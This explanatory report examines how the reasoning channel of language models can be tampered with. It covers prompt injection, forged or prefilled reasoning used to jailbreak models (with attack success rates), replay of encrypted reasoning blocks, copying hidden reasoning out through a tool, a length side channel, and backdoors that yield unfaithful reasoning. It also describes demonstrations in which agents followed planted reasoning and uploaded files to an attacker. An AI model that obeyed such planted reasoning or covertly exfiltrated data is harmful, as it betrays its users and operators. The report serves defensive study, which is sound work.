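# Protecting the reasoning channel of language models from tampering and prompt injection

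## The reasoning channel and the ways it can be tampered with

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. In an example from *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the model goes through the divisions one by one before it replies. A model's context is all the text available to it at a given moment, and the reasoning channel is the part of the context reserved for working. The text the model writes there for one task is a reasoning trace, which much of the literature calls a "chain of thought."

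Step-by-step reasoning makes models better at mathematics, programming and long tasks, since each step can build on the last. But the model also acts on what it finds in the reasoning channel, so an outsider who can insert text there, or make text elsewhere pass for the model's own reasoning, can steer what the model does. The outsider might get it to give an answer that breaks the operator's rules or, if it is an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task), to send a private file to a stranger.

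### One stream of tokens

Language models read and write tokens, short pieces of text that software converts to numbers. Everything a model reads, including the operator's instructions, the user's question, web pages and the model's own earlier reasoning, reaches it as a single sequence of tokens. Developers divide this sequence into sections and give each one a role (system, user, tool, reasoning or answer) that shows where the text comes from. Reserved control tokens mark where each section begins and ends.

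OpenAI (2025) published the whole message format for gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. The format, called harmony, has seven control tokens. Token 200006 opens a message, 200008 separates the header (which names the role) from the content, and 200007 closes the message. The model's own messages go into one of three channels: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for most tool calls, and "final" for the answer. Reasoning in harmony is therefore an assistant message with a channel label, which does the same job as the thinking tags many other models use.

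One of OpenAI's examples is a question about the weather. In order, the stream looks like this:

| Label | What the stretch contains | Who supplies the text |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model's identity, the date, the level of reasoning effort, the valid channels | Whoever runs the model |
| Developer | A request for a friendly tone; descriptions of the weather functions | Whoever built the application |
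| User | A question about the weather in San Francisco | The person using the application |
| Assistant, analysis | One sentence of reasoning: this needs the current-weather function | The model |
| Assistant, commentary | A call to that function, with San Francisco as the location | The model |
| Tool | The result: sunny, 20 degrees | The weather service |
| Assistant, final | The forecast, in words for the user | The model |

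The model stops after the function call because it cannot fetch the weather itself. Software outside the model runs the function, appends the result and submits the entire sequence again, including the sentence of reasoning. The model then continues to the last row. On this second pass, the model's earlier reasoning is part of its input, supplied by whatever program stored it. OpenAI tells developers to drop old reasoning once the model has given a final answer but to pass it back during tool use, so reasoning can leave the model and return many times during a long agentic task.

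Harmony also ranks the roles in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool, and the model should follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. It should treat a tool result as information and never follow it as an instruction. Prompt injection is an attack that makes the model obey low-ranking text as if it had a higher rank. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the text in material that the model reads for somebody else. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) lists files, tool outputs, responses from network services and queued emails as possible carriers. A direct injection usually targets the operator, for instance to extract customer records from the system text. An indirect injection usually targets the user, who may never see the injected text.

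### Why the reasoning carries trust

Training rewards good final answers, and a model gets more of them right if it relies on the reasoning it has just written. It would gain little from that reasoning if it then worked out every step again. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the reasoning label comes to mean to the model that the text is its own reasoning and that it should "trust it and act on its conclusions".

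The model has no separate record of who wrote each token. It generates each token from the tokens before it, and a token has the same numerical ID whether the model produced it or somebody inserted it.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, measured how much text inserted into a model's reasoning changes its answers. They wrote 50 requests for top-five lists, each with one item that almost always appears, such as Einstein among the greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a short note at the start of the reasoning that told the model to leave that item out, for either an absurd reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one. Across 45,000 samples from three open-weight models, the expected item appeared in more than 99% of answers when the reasoning was left alone. With the note, the two Qwen models included it in fewer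 than 15% of answers, while DeepSeek-R1 included it in 26% with the absurd reason and 44% with the plausible one. Oddly, the absurd reason worked better on DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the model was not weighing the reason very carefully.

In a smaller case study by the same researchers, the model's explanation for the omission depended on where the note appeared. The model attributed the omission to the user's request when the note was in the user's message, and when the note was in the system text, it remarked that the assistant's thinking section mentioned avoiding the item. It treated the note as its own decision only when the note was inside the reasoning.

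Harmony's ranking offers little help, even though it places assistant text below the user's, because it resolves conflicts between instructions. A line of reasoning reads as a conclusion the model has already reached after considering the instructions, so there may be no conflict to resolve.

### Integrity and faithfulness

A trace has integrity if the model wrote it in this conversation and nobody has changed, moved or forged it. Faithfulness is a separate property. A trace is faithful if it truthfully reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a faithful trace as one where the prompt influences the answer through the reasoning, and an unfaithful trace as one where some of that influence bypasses the reasoning, however sensible the reasoning looks.

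A trace can have integrity and still be unfaithful. For example, a model may adopt an answer hinted at in the prompt, while its reasoning argues for that answer on other grounds and never mentions the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several studies that found models doing this. The model itself produced every token in such a trace, so a check for tampering would correctly pass it.

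The list without Einstein is the opposite case, because the trace shows the true reason for the omission, but in a note that the model did not write. When Hao and colleagues asked the models why the item was missing, the models gave the inserted reason in only 1% to 18% of cases where it was absurd, and in 14% to 71% where it was plausible. They mostly made up another reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. Asking a model whether someone has interfered with its reasoning is therefore a poor test.

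Cryptography can establish the integrity of a reasoning trace but can't help determine its faithfulness. Studying faithfulness still requires integrity first, because a monitor that searches a trace for signs of bad intent reveals little about the model if an outsider wrote the incriminating or reassuring part.

### Raw, summarised and hidden reasoning

Raw reasoning is the sequence of tokens that the model wrote, summarised reasoning is a paraphrase of it, and hidden reasoning comes back with no readable text. Which of these a customer gets depends mostly on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. The provider runs a hosted model, and customers' software sends requests to it through an interface called an API, while an open-weight model is one that customers can download and run themselves.

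The large American providers hide raw reasoning from customers. Anthropic returns either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. OpenAI offers optional summaries but no raw text, according to its guide to reasoning models. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers models up to Gemini 3.5, describes summaries as off by default. The model may still need its earlier reasoning on the next turn, so a provider that does not store the conversation gives the customer's software an encrypted package, called a reasoning block, to send back.

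A summary of a model's reasoning is weak evidence for or against tampering, because it leaves things out and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. If a developer types new text into the empty reasoning field and sends the block back, Claude's API ignores the text and rebuilds the reasoning from the encrypted copy.

*Thinking Mode* describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, instead returns reasoning to the caller as readable text, in an ordinary string beside the answer. For requests that involve tools, the caller must send the string back with every later request or the API returns an error. The program that holds the conversation therefore also holds the reasoning, and can edit it as easily as the user's question.

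The operator of an open-weight model can see everything the model generates, including its raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises operators not to show this raw text to end users, since it may contain harmful material or reveal the operator's own rules. The operator also assembles the token stream and can write anything into any part of it. When a hosting company serves the model to others, the company assembles the stream instead and decides what to refuse.

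### Five routes, and who can take them

The most common way to write directly into a model's turn is prefill, where the caller supplies the first words of the turn and the model continues from them. The other routes need less access or a different kind of access.

| Route | Who can use it | Which defence applies |
|---|---|---|
| Writing directly into the channel | Whoever runs an open-weight model; an API caller, if the service accepts prefill or editable reasoning | Rejecting prefill; keeping reasoning on the server or authenticating it |
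| Forging reasoning in user or tool text | An end user or API caller (direct injection); the author of a web page, file or email (indirect injection) | Neutralising control tokens in the input; training; detection before the model acts |
| Replaying a genuine reasoning block | An API caller; an outsider who gets a block into someone else's saved session | Binding each block to its user, conversation and position |
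| Padding the input so that the reasoning drifts | Anyone who can supply long text, including an end user or the author of a web page | Limits on untrusted text; safety checks outside the model |
| Planting a trigger in the weights | The supplier of a model, or of an adapter (a small add-on to the weights) | Weights from trusted sources; detection of triggered reasoning |

Writing directly into the reasoning channel gives an attacker the most control, but the people who can do it are mostly paying customers and operators, who could use it to get the model to break the provider's rules. An end user or someone who writes a web page normally can't reach the channel unless the application copies their text into it. Anthropic has partly blocked direct writing by making its models from Claude 4.6 onward reject requests that prefill the final assistant turn.

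Forged reasoning is outside text written to pass as the model's own reasoning. Attackers need no special access to use it, so it is the main worry for anyone whose agent reads the open web. They may imitate the model's control tokens or just its style. Filtering out the tokens is not enough, because models infer the source of text partly from its style. Ye and colleagues call this weakness role confusion.

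In a replay attack, a caller submits a genuine reasoning block outside its original context. Encryption alone does not prevent this, although it does stop the caller from rewriting the block. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attacker. One generates blocks on a personal account and feeds them to another model from the same provider. The other takes blocks from session logs that developers have published, or inserts a prepared block into a log that a victim will later continue. Anthropic and OpenAI have since tied blocks more closely to their origin on their newest models.

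Padding and planted triggers are hard to fit under the definition of integrity, because in both cases the model writes every word of the trace itself. Padding changes only what the model has read beforehand. Illendula and colleagues saw preliminary signs that a larger context weakens the protections in the system text. A planted trigger, or backdoor, changes the model. *Unreal Thinking* (2026) defines it as behaviour that stays normal on ordinary input and shifts to what the attacker wants when a particular trigger appears. The paper studies a version, delivered through an adapter, that affects the reasoning as well as the answer. Signing the trace does not defend against this kind of backdoor, because the signature would still be valid.

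Backdoors also differ in how much evidence they leave in the reasoning trace. The one in *MirageBackdoor* (2026) makes the model produce natural-looking reasoning and then a wrong answer, so the trace is genuine and clean but unfaithful. The paper assumes an attacker who publishes the poisoned model on a public hub as a high-quality release. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that read images, where a visual trigger makes the model reason correctly for a while and then change course. The change is visible in the trace, but it can look like the self-correction that reasoning models often do, and neither its wording nor the changed answer reliably distinguishes the two.

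A related attack targets an agent's notes rather than the reasoning channel itself. Many agents store a record of their reasoning in a file or database and re-read it before each step. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) studied forged entries that record a safety check as already done, which lead the agent to skip it. The attacker needs write access to the store, which a compromised plugin might have. Signing entries does not help, because the plugin's forgeries carry valid signatures. Rahman and Kim's defence ignores the wording of the notes and keeps a separate log that only the code that carries out actions can write to. The agent can skip a check only if this log records that the check ran. They tested the defence on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, which are now old models, but it does not rely on the model's judgement.

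### Counting successful attacks

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. Studies define this goal differently enough that their rates can seldom be compared directly.

Illendula and colleagues use two definitions of a successful attack. In their first experiment, an attack succeeded if any complete value from a protected customer database appeared word for word in either the model's reasoning or its answer. Of the 629 runs that leaked something, 20.8% leaked it only in the reasoning, so scoring only the answers would have lowered the reported rate by about a fifth. In their second experiment, an attack succeeded only if the agent finished a malicious task, and a person read every transcript to check. If the agent began the task and then gave up, the attack counted as a failure.

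Rahman and Kim add a comparison with a clean run. They count an attack as successful only if the agent takes the safe action without the forgery and the unsafe one with it, which excludes mistakes the agent would have made anyway. They also report a margin of error, which is most useful when a defence seems perfect. Their log-based check allowed no successes in 300 attempts per model with reworded forgeries, but with that sample size the true success rate could still be as high as 1.3%.

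## Restricting who can write and read the reasoning

The reasoning channel needs separate read and write permissions, like files on a shared computer. The need to restrict writing is more obvious, but restricting reading also matters because seeing a reasoning trace helps an outsider forge reasoning elsewhere.

### Prefill and its uses

Prefill has many harmless uses. A program that needs its answer in JSON, a common data format, can supply the opening bracket, and the model will usually continue in JSON. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide to older models, also recommends prefill for skipping preambles and keeping a character consistent in role-play. In the example in DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, the developer asks for code, prefills the marker that opens a Python block, and sets the API to stop at the closing marker, so the response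 contains only the program.

Attackers can also use prefill, supplying the first words of a compliant answer so that the model is already past the point where it would normally refuse. *Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that this mostly fails on reasoning models, which still consider the request before they answer. A caller who can also write the reasoning removes that protection.

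### What happens when an outsider writes the reasoning

Chen and colleagues tested this with 1,883 harmful requests from five benchmarks. One attack cut the reasoning short. They added the control tokens that open and close the reasoning stage to the user's message, after the request, with a few words between the tokens asserting that the request was allowed. The model then behaved as if it had finished reasoning and went straight to the answer. Another attack, which did not depend on control tokens, replaced the reasoning with a detailed plan for the answer.

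The models refused nearly everything when asked directly. The table gives attack success rates with the outside text added, as ranges across the five benchmarks. Researchers had trained the TARS and SafeChain models specifically to reason about safety.

| Model | Reasoning cut short | Reasoning replaced |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, through a hosted API | 57–70% | 88–92% |
| gpt-oss-120b, through a hosted API | 88–96% | 94–97% |
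| TARS | 83% | 95% |
| SafeChain | 97% | 98% |

The larger gpt-oss model was easier to attack than the smaller one, and raising the reasoning effort did not help. Other models were harder to attack. On Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, cutting the reasoning short worked in less than 2% of attempts on one benchmark, so some models can still refuse when they skip the reasoning. Replacing that model's reasoning was more effective, with harm scores of 28 to 74 out of 100 depending on the benchmark.

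To find out why the attacks work, the researchers took reasoning that gpt-oss-20b had written for harmless prompts and fed it back through the user's message. The model's next-token predictions were identical to those in a normal run, as one would expect if the token sequences matched. The researchers also copied internal activations from the reasoning stage of refused requests into runs where the model had complied, and the outcome flipped in all 50 cases. The answer depends on what the reasoning stage contains, regardless of who put it there.

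On gpt-oss-20b, stripping control tokens from the user's text reduced the success rate of the crudest attack, which cuts the reasoning short, to nearly zero. But a variant without control tokens succeeded 38% to 50% of the time, and replacing the reasoning still worked 85% of the time. Rejecting answers without a complete reasoning stage reduced the 85% figure to 54%.

Chen and colleagues could not try the token-based attack on GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.8 because the providers reserve the control tokens. Attacks that rely on wording alone still had some effect, with harm scores ranging from 42 on GPT-5.4-nano to 14 on Claude Opus 4.8. Reserving the tokens is therefore worth doing, but the provider still depends on the model's own judgement to resist wording-based attacks.

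In *BRAINWASHEDLLM*, Poorghaffar Aghdam, Yıldırım and Sav (2026) wrote directly at the start of the model's reasoning, so their attack needed no such disguises. They trained a small model to produce reasoning that raises no objections, then gave that reasoning to four larger open-weight models to continue. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of five attempts produced a harmful answer. The success rate rose from 20% to 88% on Qwen3-32B, from 48% to 90% on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, from 22% to 98% on Magistral-Small and from 24% to 74% on Gemma-4-31B.

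They propose limiting the user's control of the reasoning channel, which they call the reasoning buffer. The service would refuse prefilled reasoning and start every trace from a token that the system chooses. They did not test this defence, but they expect it to make attacks less reliable without ending them, because a user can still word a request so that the model's own reasoning is likely to go the way the user wants.

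### Which services accept prefill, and who can refuse it

Anthropic has gone furthest in removing prefill. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* advises developers whose prefilled requests now return an error to put instructions in the system text instead. The *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that prefill can also return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for high-volume work released in October. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 still accepted prefill in August 2026, and Panfilov and colleagues used prefill on that model to get hidden reasoning copied out. Removing a feature from new models does not fully prevent attacks that use it while the provider still serves an older model that has it.

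Google seems to have made a similar change. EvoLink, which resells access to models, tells its customers that Gemini 3.5 and later return an error if the last message in a request belongs to the model. This evidence is second-hand, though a reseller has good reason to get it right. LiteLLM is a library that connects programs to many providers. Its documentation, *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as accepting prefilled answers, but the Anthropic entry is out of date for newer models.

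DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* describes a beta service that lets the caller prefill both the start of the answer and the reasoning that comes before it. Refusing these prefills would not stop an attacker from using them, because DeepSeek also publishes model weights, and the attacker could download a model and write any text into its reasoning or answer. The risk is to developers who build products on the API and let text from strangers reach those fields.

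Nobody can enforce a ban on prefill against someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine, because that person can change the software that imposes the ban. Training can make the model less likely to follow odd reasoning, but an attack may still work.

A company that hosts the same weights for other people can protect the reasoning much better, because its customers have no direct access to the token stream. It can accept messages only as a role and text, convert any control tokens in that text to ordinary characters, reject requests that end in the model's own turn, and start each new trace from an empty channel. Chen and colleagues reached the gpt-oss models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosting companies, and the attack built on control tokens succeeded in up to 96% of attempts. Some of those successes may have come from the wording alone, but a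 rate that high makes it likely that at least some hosts let the control tokens through.

### How readable reasoning helps a forger

An attacker who can see a model's reasoning can copy its style and, when the model refuses, learn why. Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues describe two earlier attacks that use this. H-CoT sends the model milder versions of a harmful question, collects the resulting reasoning and then imitates it. AutoRAN rewords the request after each refusal to get around the objections in the model's reasoning.

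Reading the target's reasoning helps an attacker but isn't essential. *BRAINWASHEDLLM* used a small model to write its forgeries and built the attack without querying the targets. Its success rates were at most 16 percentage points below those of H-CoT, which uses the target's reasoning and succeeded against the same four models 90% to 98% of the time. The two attacks used different sets of harmful requests, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much reading the reasoning helps. Even so, a provider that hides its traces should expect to make forgery only somewhat harder.

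### What leaks through the length

An encrypted trace can still reveal its length. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green used this to recover a secret from a model. Green put the secret in the application's instructions, along with a strict rule against telling the user. Then, as a user, Green asked the model to do a small calculation if a particular bit of the secret was 0 and a very long one if it was 1, with the same visible answer either way. The model never disclosed the bit, but the long calculation produced far more reasoning, so the length of the trace revealed it.

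Green recovered one byte this way, using ten trials for each of its eight bits. The difference was visible in the size of the encrypted block, the number of reasoning tokens reported by the API, and the time the model took to reply. Someone using a chat window can't see encrypted blocks or token counts, but they can time a reply.

Better encryption would not fix this, because the length depends on how the model reasoned about the secret, which happens before anything is encrypted. Green suggests that models might have to apply a policy check before they reason about a request, but notes that such a check often requires reasoning too. A simpler precaution is for developers to keep secrets out of the instructions. OpenAI told Green it could not reproduce the result. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might change its documentation to warn developers. Green thought this was fair,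 except that it relies on developers.

The attack is slow, and it recovers only secrets that are in the model's context. Green had hoped to extract the providers' own system prompts, but concluded that the models have none when a developer uses the API, although they will readily make one up.

### Copying hidden reasoning out through a tool

Token counts can also help someone steal the reasoning. *EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an API customer gives the model a note-taking tool and asks it to record its reasoning there. The first note is usually a short, polished version. The tool then returns a message saying the note is incomplete, and the model tries again. The model can still copy the full trace because reasoning stays in the context during tool use. The attacker compares the notes with the API's count of reasoning tokens and keeps the one closest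 in length.

Qu and colleagues counted a copy as successful if its length was within 10% of the original's and at least 90% of the original's tokens matched exactly. After automatic tuning of the tool's replies, the attack succeeded on 66% of test questions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 42% with GLM-5.2 and 31% with Qwen3.5-Plus. These models return their reasoning openly, so the researchers could hide it from the attacker and later compare it with the copies. For five Gemini and Claude models they had no originals, so they could check only lengths and summaries. The longest copy, from Gemini 2.5, had 33,463 tokens, while the reported length of the original was 32,948. Some failed attempts still revealed internal policies, which could help a forger.

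They then tested several defences on 100 questions. The percentages below are averages over the three models with readable reasoning. In the last column, the attacker retuned the attack with the defence in place.

| Defence | Original attack | Attack tuned again |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | – |
| Deleting the reasoning after the first tool call | 0% | Not tested |
| System text that forbids copying out reasoning | 5% | 10% |
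| Hiding the count of reasoning tokens | 15% | 30% |
| Hiding all token counts | 12–15% | Not tested |
| Adding random error of up to 10% to the count | 17% | Not tested |
| Adding random error of 20–30% to the count | 13% | Not tested |

Deleting the reasoning works because it leaves nothing to copy, but the model needs that reasoning to continue its task, so Qu and colleagues treat deletion as an ideal case, not a practical option. Hiding only the count of reasoning tokens fails once the attacker adapts, because the API still reports the total for billing and the attacker can estimate the reasoning count by subtraction. Hiding every count prevents this and leaves the attacker with little to tune against, so the researchers tried three simpler ways of choosing the best note instead. Hiding every count would also prevent customers who pay by the token from checking their bills.

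The figures for random error are the least reassuring, because the simulated attacker took the false count as true. An attacker who knew about the error could accept a wider range of lengths or ignore the count. Random error in the count also would not hinder Green's attack when the attacker is timing the replies.

An instruction in the system text was the most effective of the practical defences, although the tuned attack still succeeded on 29% of questions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This defence depends on the model obeying one piece of text over another, which is what prompt injection undermines. Anthropic also checks for requests that try to draw the internal reasoning into the answer. On several recent models, such requests may get a refusal labelled "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic has charged for these refusals since September 2026, citing the few false positives it measures in that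 category.

### Whether to hide the traces at all

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives two main reasons for keeping reasoning hidden. The first is to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the output of a better one. Anthropic describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts, and argues that the resulting models can gain dangerous abilities without the original model's safeguards. The second is to protect privacy. People share transcripts or leak them by accident, and readable reasoning could expose private information that its owner never meant to publish.

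Both are reasonable concerns, though the first is also commercial. DeepSeek has taken the opposite view. In its 2025 documentation, it told customers that they could view, display and distil its model's reasoning, according to a copy of the guide.

Hiding the reasoning can make tampering harder to notice. If a web page has taken control of someone's agent, the raw trace is likely to show the change of course, but a summary may leave it out. Customers still pay for the reasoning tokens they cannot read. Hidden reasoning limits outside researchers even more, so public evidence about the integrity of reasoning is thinnest for the proprietary models that hide it. Qu and colleagues could measure their copies exactly only on models with readable reasoning, and Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues ran all their tests on open-weight models.

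Hiding traces looks like a weak defence against forgery. The blind attack did nearly as well as the ones that used the target's reasoning, and a patient customer may be able to copy much of a hidden trace. The case for hiding traces to prevent distillation is stronger, but that protects the provider's model and, indirectly, the public. It does little for a customer who wants to know whether someone has interfered with a conversation. Blocking writes is much easier to justify, because most developers lose only a convenient way to set the format of an answer.

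Providers could also hide traces from the public but let some outsiders read them. Anthropic already restricts Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has verified, and a provider could vet researchers in a similar way before giving them access to raw reasoning. Ordinary users would still have to rely on the researchers' findings, but someone outside the company could examine the reasoning.

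## Encrypted reasoning blocks and how they were replayed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send customers their models' hidden reasoning in encrypted blocks to store. Until the summer of 2026, those blocks also worked in conversations, accounts and models other than the ones they came from.

### Why the customer holds the block

An API is stateless if the server keeps nothing between requests, so the customer's software has to send the whole conversation every time. OpenAI's main API can work with or without stored conversations. When OpenAI stores the conversation, the customer refers to earlier reasoning by an ID. Some organisations have compliance rules that forbid such storage, and for them OpenAI offers an arrangement called zero data retention. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) illustrates it with o3, a reasoning model from that year, and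 a question about the weather in Paris:

1. The customer's software sends the question with a description of a weather function, and asks for encrypted reasoning.
2. The model reasons, calls the function and stops. OpenAI returns the call and the encrypted reasoning, and keeps no copy.
3. The software runs the function, which reports 20 degrees. It adds the block, the call and the result to the original question and sends everything back.
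4. OpenAI decrypts the block in memory. The model reads its earlier reasoning together with the result and answers that it is about 20 °C in Paris. OpenAI then discards the decrypted text.

At the third step, the provider relies on the customer to return the right block in the right place.

OpenAI reported that returning the reasoning improved results by about 3% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. With OpenAI's models of that time, the API ignored a block once the model had finished its answer. Most recent Claude models keep the reasoning from every earlier turn, so a long conversation can accumulate many blocks. Google calls its blocks thought signatures, and according to its *Thought signatures*, Gemini 3 models return an error if one is missing during a function call.

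Providers have reasons besides zero data retention to store blocks with the customer. Anthropic sends the blocks to customers even for Claude Fable 5.2, which requires 30 days of data retention. Client-side storage means the provider doesn't have to keep every conversation ready for use, and it lets a customer move a conversation to another cloud platform or another model. In November 2026 Anthropic began testing message threads, which keep the conversation on its servers, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request, so a customer who wants to continue the next day still needs the blocks.

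### What authenticated encryption guarantees

As of July 2026, no provider had described its cryptography in detail, as Panfilov and colleagues noted. The blocks behave like the output of authenticated encryption, a standard way to keep a message secret and detect any change to it. Its main parts are:

- **Key (K):** a secret that only the provider holds.
- **Nonce (N):** a number that the provider must never use twice with the same key.
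- **Plaintext (P) and ciphertext (C):** the readable reasoning and its scrambled form.
- **Associated data (A):** optional information, such as the model's name, that stays readable but that nobody can change unnoticed.
- **Authentication tag (T):** a short code, computed with the key, that covers all of the above.

To make a block, the provider computes

(C, T) = Encrypt(K, N, A, P)

and sends the customer N, A, C and T. When the block comes back, it computes

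Decrypt(K, N, A, C, T)

which gives P if the tag is correct and an error otherwise. Changing a single bit of the nonce, the associated data, the ciphertext or the tag produces the error. Without the key, a customer can neither read the reasoning nor make a new block that passes.

The second formula doesn't depend on which request the block arrived in, so a block still decrypts correctly if someone copies it into a stranger's conversation. Panfilov and colleagues describe this gap as authenticating a block's content without its context. To fix it, the provider would have to include the user and conversation in the associated data and compare them with each incoming request.

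The replays are consistent with what the providers promised. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a guide to older Claude models on Amazon's cloud, describes the encrypted field as a way to verify that Claude generated the block. A replayed block passes that check because Claude did generate it, but it does not meet the stricter standard of integrity, which also requires the model to have written the reasoning in the current conversation.

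### Green's replay tests

Matthew Green became interested in the blocks while setting up a personal agent, when an error message mentioned a signature on Claude's thinking. The signature suggested that tampering with the thinking must matter. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, from May 2026, describes Green's tests, which began with attempts to alter the blocks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs both returned an error if any encrypted data had changed. Green also could not move a field from one Anthropic block to another, because each block contains several encrypted fields that authenticate one another.

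Green's only complaint about the encryption itself was that Anthropic's 12-byte nonces were probably a bit too short. If a provider picks 12-byte nonces at random, the chance that at least two of *n* blocks share one is about *n*²/2⁹⁷, or roughly six in a million for a trillion blocks. The risk is small, but with the encryption methods Green thought likely, a single repeat can reveal information about both messages and help an attacker forge a tag.

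Replaying unmodified blocks was much easier. The APIs accepted old blocks later in the same session, in other sessions and in other accounts. OpenAI's blocks also worked across models, while the Claude models were more restrictive about this.

An API might accept a block that the model then ignores, so Green looked for signs that the model had used the contents. In one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number. Green replayed the block in a new session on a different account, and the model produced the same number without being asked for it. Most replays had no visible effect, however, and Green did not show that replay could do much harm. Data that the model had been told to keep secret in the original session usually stayed secret after the replay too.

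Green inferred that each provider was probably encrypting everyone's reasoning with a single global key. This would matter most to customers with zero data retention, since their reasoning would depend on the same key as everybody else's. The tests do not quite prove that there is a single key, because a provider could have many keys, use a label on each block to find the right one, and never check who sent the block. Replay would work equally well under that design, but a stolen key would expose fewer customers.

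There is also evidence that OpenAI was already checking some blocks. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes failures among LiteLLM users who spread their requests over several accounts with OpenAI or Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which also serves OpenAI's models. The first request in a conversation succeeded, but a later one failed if it went to a different account, with an error that the block's "organization_id did not match the target organization". These failures occurred in February 2026, three months before Green replayed blocks between accounts without trouble. In *Codex App*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user of OpenAI's coding agent reports the same error after switching from a ChatGPT login to an API key mid-session.

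Kankute and colleagues took the error to mean that each organisation had its own encryption key. The wording fits a shared key at least as well, because the server could evidently tell which organisation the block came from and compare it with the sender's. The most likely explanation for the conflicting reports is that OpenAI ran this check only on some routes or models. That would offer little protection, because an attacker could choose one without it.

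Green reported the replays and the length side channel to both companies. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the findings, and Anthropic said it saw no security implications in them. Green still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts before someone found a way to exploit this.

### Three kinds of compatibility

By early July, Panfilov and colleagues had found several uses. They distinguish three kinds of compatibility. With session compatibility, a user can reorder blocks or reuse them in another conversation, and so invent a history in which the model has already thought something through. With user compatibility, someone can use blocks from another person's account. With model compatibility, a block from one model works in another. Blocks from all three providers had session and user compatibility. Model compatibility varied:

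| Provider | Blocks that worked in other models, July 2026 | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Blocks from any Claude model tested worked in any other | Claude Fable 5's blocks worked only in Claude Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | Blocks from older models worked in all three GPT-5.6 models | GPT-5.6 blocks did not work in older models |
| Google | Blocks from any Gemini 3 model tested worked in any other | None among these models |

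The researchers counted a pair of models as compatible only if the second model responded to the contents of the block. This test is stricter than checking whether the API returned an error.

Compatibility also depended on where in the conversation the block went. Every GPT and Gemini model tested, and the Claude 4.5 models, accepted a foreign block in the turn they were writing. Newer Claude models did not, but a block in an earlier turn could still influence them because they keep old reasoning. Models that discard reasoning from finished turns ignore a block placed there. This may explain why some of Green's replays had no visible effect, since the API can drop a block without an error.

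Compatibility had ordinary uses, such as letting a customer switch to a cheaper model halfway through a task, or a provider reroute a request, without losing the reasoning so far. Kankute and colleagues report that without it, LiteLLM had to label every block with the account it came from so that its software could send the block back there.

### Instructions hidden in a block

An attacker cannot write a block directly, but can get a model to write one by giving it an instruction, letting it reason about the instruction, and keeping the encrypted result. The block is genuine and contains the model's own wording of what the attacker wants. Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated two attacks of this kind.

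In the first, they had o4-mini, a small older model, reason about a supposed rule that it should back up every PowerPoint file to an outside address. They put the resulting block into a conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, and asked for a script to add a thank-you slide to a presentation. The script added the slide and also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server. The rule appeared nowhere in the readable conversation.

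The second demonstration used a long run by Claude Opus 4.7 on PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train language models. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 produce a reasoning block about keeping a log of the research methods and uploading it, then inserted the block near the end of the run. When Opus 4.7 continued from there, it kept the log and uploaded it after every change.

Long runs are expensive, so a researcher who wants to build on a published one may prefer to resume it rather than pay to repeat it. Green also raised the possibility that an application that carelessly passes users' messages to the API might let a user insert a whole block in the API's own data format, in which case the victim would not need to download anything.

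The victim can't inspect the block, and a readable summary saved beside it is not a reliable guide to its contents. Green could freely change the unencrypted parts of a block, so an attacker might be able to attach a harmless summary to a harmful one. A genuine summary can also mislead. In the reasoning that Panfilov and colleagues decoded for one maths problem, Claude Opus 4.8 began by recalling an answer, but the official summary described it working through the geometry.

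These are demonstrations, and the researchers do not report how often the attacks succeed or whether the same instructions would have worked as ordinary text. A monitor that only searches the conversation for suspicious instructions would find nothing, but someone who read the PowerPoint script would find the upload, and a monitor watching the agent's network traffic could notice the log being sent out.

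In both cases, a stronger model followed a block written by a weaker one. A weaker model may be easier to persuade, and the stronger model never receives the original request, only reasoning that appears to be its own.

### Recovering the text, and what public logs contained

Green had mostly failed to get secrets out of replayed blocks. Panfilov and colleagues succeeded by replaying them in the other direction, giving a strong model's block to a weaker model from the same provider and persuading it to write out the reasoning. They did not have to break the encryption, because the provider's server decrypted the block for the weaker model, as it would in any conversation. The weaker model also had less training to keep reasoning private.

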